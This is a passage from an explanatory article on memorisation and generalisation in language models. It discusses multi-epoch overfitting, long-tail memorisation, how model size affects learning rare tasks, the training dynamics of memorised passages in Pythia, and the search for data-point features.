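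Averaging several models is another remedy. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained language models repeatedly on 10 million to 100 million tokens. The loss on new text was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes and then rose. Averaging the outputs of four models reduced this rise. With the same training compute, the four-model average also had a loss 0.16 lower than a single model twice as wide.

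Their theory links the late rise to the interpolation threshold. It describes models that apply a trained output layer to random features. If the number of parameters equals the number of examples, the test error eventually grows as the square root of training time, even without label noise. All of this growth comes from differences between models with different random features, so averaging E models divides the growth by E. If there are more or fewer parameters than examples, the growth stops. The theory may explain why averaging helps language models, although language models learn their features and do not have such a clear threshold.

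Neither study shows a second descent in language models, but both show that overfitting returns when text is scarce. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still lists a theory of repeated training as an urgent open problem, and leaves open whether a language model could ever fit its training text exactly without harm.

Published scaling curves may also look smooth because some runs were left out. Kim and colleagues note that in a widely used formula for repeated data, the loss falls with every pass, but that its developers had excluded most of the runs that overfitted. Jeffares and van der Schaar are therefore right about models trained for about one pass over an enormous corpus, which show no peak because developers avoid the conditions that produce it.

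### Rare features and the long tail

A model that can store only 0.05% of its training text can still memorise a lot of text. A book of 100,000 words has about 130,000 tokens, or roughly 60 kilobytes at 3.7 bits per token. If the 8-billion-parameter model used all its capacity to store such books, it could hold 60,000 of them.

The average also hides large differences in frequency. Every feature in the toy data is equally common, but word frequencies are very uneven. Liu and colleagues found that a token's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank.

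Suppose the toy data followed the same pattern, with the feature of rank i occurring in one example in i. With 10,000 features, an example would contain about ten of them on average. After 1,000 examples, only the 100 most common features would have appeared at least ten times. That number would rise to 1,000 after 10,000 examples and to all 10,000 after 100,000. If the ten-appearances rule applied to each feature separately, the switch would come at a different dataset size for each one. A language model could be far past the switch for common phrases while still storing rare names one by one. This gradual change would also spread out any bump in test loss.

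Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that storing rare cases can be necessary for good predictions on new data. Many kinds of data have a long tail of example types that are each very rare but together make up a substantial share of the data.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, and a fifth of the data comes from 2,000 rare kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. About 37% of these kinds, or 736, will appear exactly once in the training set, and they will account for about 7.4% of new examples. A model that treated every one-off example as an accident and ignored it would have no examples to use for that 7.4%. The model can't distinguish useful one-offs from real accidents, such as wrong labels, but fitting the accidents does little harm if new examples seldom resemble them.

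The toy network lacks this benefit because new examples rarely resemble stored ones. It shows that memorised examples can share a small space, but it is a poor guide to whether memorising them is harmful.

### How larger models learn rare tasks

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to rare material when it competes with common material. They began with a linear network that must learn several tasks through one shared layer of limited width. They proved that the best such network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to it.

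For example, suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and its features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. A rare task makes up the other 5% and has one feature that contributes 1. The rare feature has a utility of 0.05, which falls between the utilities of the common task's fourth feature (0.059) and fifth feature (0.038). A network of width 4 therefore learns only the common task, while a network of width 5 also learns the rare one.

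Training adds a second obstacle, because a network has to retain what it learns about a rare task until that task next appears. A narrow network still has features of the common tasks to learn, so updates from those tasks keep changing the weights and overwrite what it has just learned about the rare task. A wide network soon learns the common tasks well, and their updates then become weak.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues tested this in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, which they trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted two artificial tasks into the text. One compares two tokens in a hidden order, and the other adds them modulo a number. Each task used 100 tokens, giving 10,000 possible pairs, and half of these were for training. At the lowest rate, one pair every ten batches, each training pair appeared only about once in a full run.

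Larger models learned rarer tasks, and they also correctly answered pairs they had never seen, so they had not just memorised the training pairs. For modular addition, the larger models grokked when the task was frequent enough. This is a partial exception to Jeffares and van der Schaar's observation that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have failed, though the task was artificial.

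The timing of the examples also mattered. The models learned the task less well when the researchers inserted the same number of examples in larger groups, further apart.

The researchers measured overwriting by comparing the direction in which ordinary text changed certain neurons with the direction that would improve the comparison task. A cosine of 0 means that the two directions are at right angles and do not interfere. The cosine averaged 0.10 ± 0.09 in the model with 20 million parameters and less than 0.0001 ± 0.02 in the one with a billion. This may be partly because random directions tend to be closer to right angles in a space with more dimensions.

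These results suggest that memorising can be a step towards generalising, whereas in the toy network stored examples and learned features compete for two dimensions. A model that retains rare examples for longer can combine them into a general rule. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues connect this with Feldman's argument. However, they tested only two tasks and no model with more than 4 billion parameters.

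### How memorisation develops during training

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed individual passages through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorised if the finished model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They called a memorised passage "recited" if the training data contained more than five copies of it, and "recollected" if it contained five or fewer. For each model they compared 32 passages of each type with 64 similar passages that the model had not memorised.

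In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on recited passages diverged from the loss on comparison passages after 256 updates. The loss on recollected passages diverged after about 1,000 updates, which is less than 1% of training. By update 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time, so memorising and generalising developed together. By contrast, memorising comes before generalising in grokking and usually after it in small image generators.

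Eichin and colleagues then estimated how each part of training changed the loss on a passage. Training on the rest of the corpus tended to raise the loss on recited passages again, mainly through the lower layers, so it takes further copies of such a passage to bring the loss back down. This fits the *Hubble* experiments, in which a model forgot texts whose copies all came in the first quarter of training. For recollected passages, training on the rest of the corpus had little effect on average, which would explain how a model can retain them from very few copies.

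Another possible explanation is that some reproduced passages are easy to predict. Morris and colleagues found that when the training set was large enough and had no duplicates, a model completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. Comparing models trained with and without each passage would distinguish the two explanations.

The method is also approximate. Eichin and colleagues inserted each passage into a simulated update at each saved checkpoint, rather than tracing the actual copies through training, and had to estimate part of the optimiser's state. They also could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that earlier work had listed as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences, so exact recitation seems to be a fragile test of memorisation.

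Larger models forgot less, which agrees with the results on rare tasks. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models also memorise random sequences faster, but Eichin and colleagues report that their own results on text contradict this.

### What the toy model leaves out

The toy network differs from a language model in ways that affect how far its results apply:

- **The task.** The toy network only has to reproduce its input. A language model has to compute the next token from the preceding ones, so its inputs and outputs are different kinds of thing.
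- **Attention.** The toy network processes one list of numbers at a time and cannot combine information from different positions in a text.
- **Relations between features.** Toy features occur independently. In the OLMo models, the comparison task used a single direction along which all 100 tokens lay in order, and modular addition used a set of waves.
- **Separate weights.** Unlike the toy network, most parts of a language model have separate tables for reading and writing information.
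- **Repetition.** Each toy network trained on every example 50,000 times, whereas a language model may make only one pass over its corpus.

Some of these simplifications probably matter little to the main result. For instance, Hobbhahn still found a bump in test loss with separate weights. In *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, he explained that he meant his networks to represent the parts of a transformer outside attention, where he guessed most memorisation happens.

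The evidence from Pythia only partly supports this guess. Training on a memorised passage had its most consistent effect in the MLP layers. But Eichin and colleagues stopped the recitation by setting the few most influential weights to zero, and most of those weights were in attention layers. This changed other predictions only slightly. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop the recitation. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) also distinguishes the components that start a memorised passage from those that continue it. The toy network has no such distinction, because it outputs a whole example in one step.

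### The search for data-point features

In the online discussion of the 2023 paper, Olah described what a data-point feature might look like in a language model. It would activate only when the preceding tokens matched one exact pattern, and it would predict the particular token that came next. Attention heads could let the same feature predict later tokens too.

A commenter questioned whether this would count as memorisation for a text such as a Bible verse, since the verse occurs in many documents and is therefore a real property of the data, much like a common three-word phrase. Olah agreed and said he used "memorisation" as a neutral word for reciting long quotations. Another commenter proposed a sliding scale. If a very simple rule, such as removing every document that contains a certain quotation, destroys a model's performance on those documents, the model had memorised them. The more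 complex the rule has to be, the more the model was generalising.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have reported a data-point feature in a language model. Some evidence suggests that long passages are stored differently. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which certain tokens at the start of a passage acted as triggers that encoded important later tokens. The model then filled in the rest using its general knowledge of language. On this account, a memorised paragraph has no single location. The attention head in the Pythia models also suggests that memorised passages share components, since disabling it affected many of them at once.

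Current methods could easily miss a data-point feature, however. Researchers usually search for features with sparse autoencoders, which learn directions that help rebuild a model's activity on a sample of text. According to *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), these autoencoders learn a separate feature for each of the most common tokens, while less common tokens share features. A direction that becomes active for one passage in a corpus of trillions of tokens would hardly improve the reconstruction, and the sample might not contain that passage.

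Researchers could search more directly by inserting made-up texts into a training corpus, as the *Hubble* project did, and looking for a direction that is active on only one of them. If removing that direction stopped the model from reproducing that text but not the others, that would be good evidence of a data-point feature.
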